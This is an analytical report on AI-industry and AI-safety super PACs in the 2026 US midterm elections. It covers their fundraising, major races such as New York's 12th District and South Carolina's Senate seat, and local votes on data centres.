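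Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws, much as President Trump does. The group also hoped to end the technology industry's argument about whether AI might overpower humanity, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*.

Leading the Future took its method from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, built up a huge fund in 2024, punished candidates who wanted stricter rules, and rewarded allies in both parties. Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

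The network announced a larger total than its super PAC disclosed in filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the super PAC and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million. The super PAC itself received a little over $50 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Donors may have pledged some of the rest but not yet paid it, or given it to the affiliates.

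Leading the Future's advertisements rarely mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune describes one for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, which called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only to say that investing in it would help defeat China. Most of the rival network's advertisements didn't mention AI either. The group's donors are among the most optimistic people in the country about AI, but they seem to have doubted that voters shared their optimism.

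### Public First and the populists

The Public First network started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It consists of a non-profit, Public First Action, and three linked committees, one for each party and one for both. The non-profit wants states to keep their power to regulate AI, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and developers of advanced AI to be required to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing.

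Anthropic is Public First Action's best-known donor. The company gave $20 million in February 2026, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums, according to WYSU (2026). By the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing more since February. Gage puts the company's total at $40 million after the election. The non-profit doesn't have to name its donors, so much of the remaining money is from unknown sources.

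Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its donation on elections, Sledge reports. The donation could still help the group's campaigns, because the group can use Anthropic's money for public education and put more of its other money into campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

The contest between the two networks was partly a dispute among optimists, because Amodei also has great hopes for AI. His company, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest in regulation, since rules it already follows would cost its rivals more. The networks' candidates differed less in their aims than the donors did. Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican whom Public First supported, told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to help turn Trump's framework into law.

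A third group of committees, the populists, wanted to punish candidates who sided with the industry. Gage, who runs an advocacy organisation, names two. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI company employees and teachers' unions, and says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together has leaders from Democratic politics, including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

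### How much they spent

Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counts $79 million of spending by AI super PACs on the races for 68 seats in Congress. The publication Transformer puts the total at $72.3 million through 6 November, and Gage uses that figure.

The totals differ mostly because the trackers count different spending. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its software collects filings from the Federal Election Commission (FEC) every six hours and replaces old versions when a committee corrects them. White's tracker lists $4.8 million of industry support for one Senate candidate, Darline Graham, while Transformer's lists $3.2 million. That difference accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the totals. Both totals exclude spending on state elections, such as the $1.2 million that a committee backed by Meta spent on state primaries in Texas.

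Transformer's figures suggest that AI's enthusiasts spent less than their opponents. Groups in favour of lighter regulation account for $27.9 million of the total, and safety and populist groups for $44.4 million. In late October, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported the opposite, with $29 million from AI's supporters and $21 million from its sceptics. But that count seems to leave out the money spent in support of Alex Bores, the New York candidate who attracted more AI money than anyone else. Including it would put the sceptics ahead.

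Either total is small by the standards of American elections. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) found that outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, so AI super PACs supplied about 2% of that. Ordinary campaigns may have run the more important advertising about AI. Democratic candidates and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

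### Early wins

On the first night of the primaries in March, all three Republicans whom Leading the Future had supported with $500,000 or more won, two in Texas and one, Laurie Buckhout, in North Carolina. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) judged that the group was almost certain to gain three new allies in Congress because the candidates' districts leaned so far right. Public First had mixed results. A Democrat it had backed with $1.6 million led by only about 1,000 votes, and three of its other candidates faced runoffs.

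The money probably helped some of these winners. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober in his primary. But the committee chose candidates who already agreed with it and had a good chance of winning, so its success rate is weak evidence of how many votes its spending won them.

### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, as a state assembly member, and Leading the Future made him its main target. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. With spending by other safety groups included, Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total for Bores at $19 million.

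Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member, who took 39% of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat a candidate who then lost, but the winner, Lasher, wants much the same AI laws. Public First, which backed the losing candidate, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Neither side can show that its money changed the result. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favourite anyway, and that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him.

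The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Consistent with this, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports an early poll that showed Bores narrowly ahead with 20% after nearly $2 million of attack advertisements. But Public First Action supplied that poll, and candidates usually become better known over months of campaigning, whether or not anyone attacks them.

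White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one new member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other politicians. If so, Leading the Future was warning them that it would spend millions of dollars attacking any politician who wrote an AI safety law. Lasher's victory weakened that warning, because he had put his name to the same law and Leading the Future had not attacked him.

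### "Data Center Darline"

After New York, Leading the Future became much more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although its network had $34 million in the bank. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts its final general-election spending at about $10 million, most of it in safe seats.

Its largest spending on a close race was in South Carolina, which normally elects Republicans. Darline Graham had entered the Senate in July to fill the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." American Mission and a related committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her.

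Her Democratic opponent, a doctor named Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. A Democratic-aligned committee ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign" to escape regulation. A poll in the last week of the campaign had the candidates tied at 48%, and Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

Graham's opponents turned the industry's money into a slogan against her, which suggests that an unpopular donor can lose a candidate votes. It is hard to tell how many, because Graham had been a senator for less than four months and Andrews campaigned just as hard on the cost of living, health care and ending the war with Iran. Researchers could compare Graham's result with those of other Republicans on the same South Carolina ballots. If she did much worse than candidates who had taken no AI money, the nickname would be a more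 likely reason.

### What voters decided about data centres

Citizens in 41 local contests voted directly on data centres or related development. According to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 proposals that would have made them easier to build. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

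The measures varied a lot. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, put conditions on data centre companies that wanted tax breaks. One town in Maine approved a 180-day pause. The count also includes a Kansas measure about large battery systems.

These towns were not typical, because questions like this usually reach the ballot where a company wants to build or opponents have organised. Almost half of the 41 contests were in Ohio. Still, the result fits the national polls. In an August University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% opposed data centres in their own communities, including 52% of Republicans. If opinion in most towns is similar, nearly every such vote will go against the industry.

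It is less clear that these were votes against AI. When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% of responses mentioned the environment, often because of water, and 15% mentioned quality of life, including noise (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, Talking Points Memo, 2026). Mahoney attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). An organiser in El Paso, Texas, told Ruddock that rural voters resented tax breaks for data centres while officials were closing their schools for lack of money (*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

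Dana, the Ohio radiographer who expects AI to discover new drugs, could vote for a ban because her electricity bill has gone up. Her vote would look the same as one from a neighbour who thinks AI will destroy humanity.

Feelings about AI did affect some voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek event that people in his focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and that some suspected they were used for surveillance. When he explained that data centres also run services such as Netflix, participants replied that those already seemed to work fine. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the same event that worries about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but that their complaints about electricity and water were not irrational.

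### AI or the Democratic wave?

In November, a candidate's party was a much better predictor of the result than which AI network had backed them. The table covers the general-election candidates that Gage and Sataua single out, and leaves out the candidates Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
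| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

Every Democrat in the table won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Four of Public First's five Republicans lost, though they should have done much better than Leading the Future's if voters had mainly been punishing candidates friendly to the AI industry.

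The table also shows that Leading the Future won a competitive general-election race, although Gage's guide says it lost every one it entered. Its candidate Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, won by about five points, while its Montana candidate lost by more than that. Public First had spent $857,000 on Moskowitz's Republican opponent, more than three times what Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz. Buckhout, one of the near-certain winners from March, lost by about three points.

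The populists' record looks more impressive, since Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both committees targeted him, and nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate. The wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez.

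Before the election, Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI, from sceptic to "booster". The day after the vote, it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. To show that being a booster hurt them, Newsweek would also need the share of boosters among Republicans re-elected in similar seats. If that share was also close to 13 in 15, the scores would not help explain the losses.

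Several politicians changed their position on data centres as the election approached, and the results followed party lines. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of them. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Husted, also a Republican, sponsored a bill to stop data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills, and he lost too.

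Surveys of voters differ on how much AI mattered. In an NBC exit poll, which Gage cites from Politico, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In Cygnal's post-election poll, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both could be accurate. A voter who is angry about prices may say prices drove her vote, but also call data centres a major factor if a pollster asks about them by name, especially if she blames them for her electricity bill. NBC's figure is therefore better evidence that voters cared about AI than that AI changed their votes.

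The Massachusetts researchers argue that the backlash against data centres and the Democratic victory were related, and that Republicans' links with an unpopular industry may have hurt them. That is plausible, since Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against data centres or the technology industry. But the researchers' August survey measured opinions of data centres, so it can't show that anyone switched parties because of them. Their evidence therefore doesn't fully support their article's headline, which says that the backlash "helped Democrats win".

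Candidates didn't have to oppose data centres to win, either. In a Utah primary in June, the Republican congressman Blake Moore beat a challenger who had attacked him over a huge proposed data centre. Moore hadn't opposed the project, but he had said local people should have a say in it.

### How each side explains the result

OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed had lost. Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". It still has more than $20 million.

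*How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) judges such groups more harshly, arguing that they inflate their success rates by giving small sums to candidates who are sure to win. Most of its figures concern cryptocurrency. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive races, and about half of its money went to candidates who eventually lost. Leading the Future's support for candidates in safe seats fits the same pattern.

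Donors can reasonably answer that safe seats are worth having. A member of Congress from a safe district may stay for decades and may remember that the industry helped them win an early primary. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group, told The Texas Tribune that lawmakers would probably at least listen to an industry that spends this much, and might be afraid to anger it. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, expected the spending to matter less. He said the super PACs were choosing candidates who already agreed with them, and that new members might have little influence over what Congress passes.

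How much lawmakers fear a super PAC also depends on its record. White thinks the cryptocurrency industry's election losses have made lawmakers fear it less, and the same could happen to Leading the Future. A South Carolina Republican deciding whether to accept its help in 2028 will know what happened to Darline Graham.
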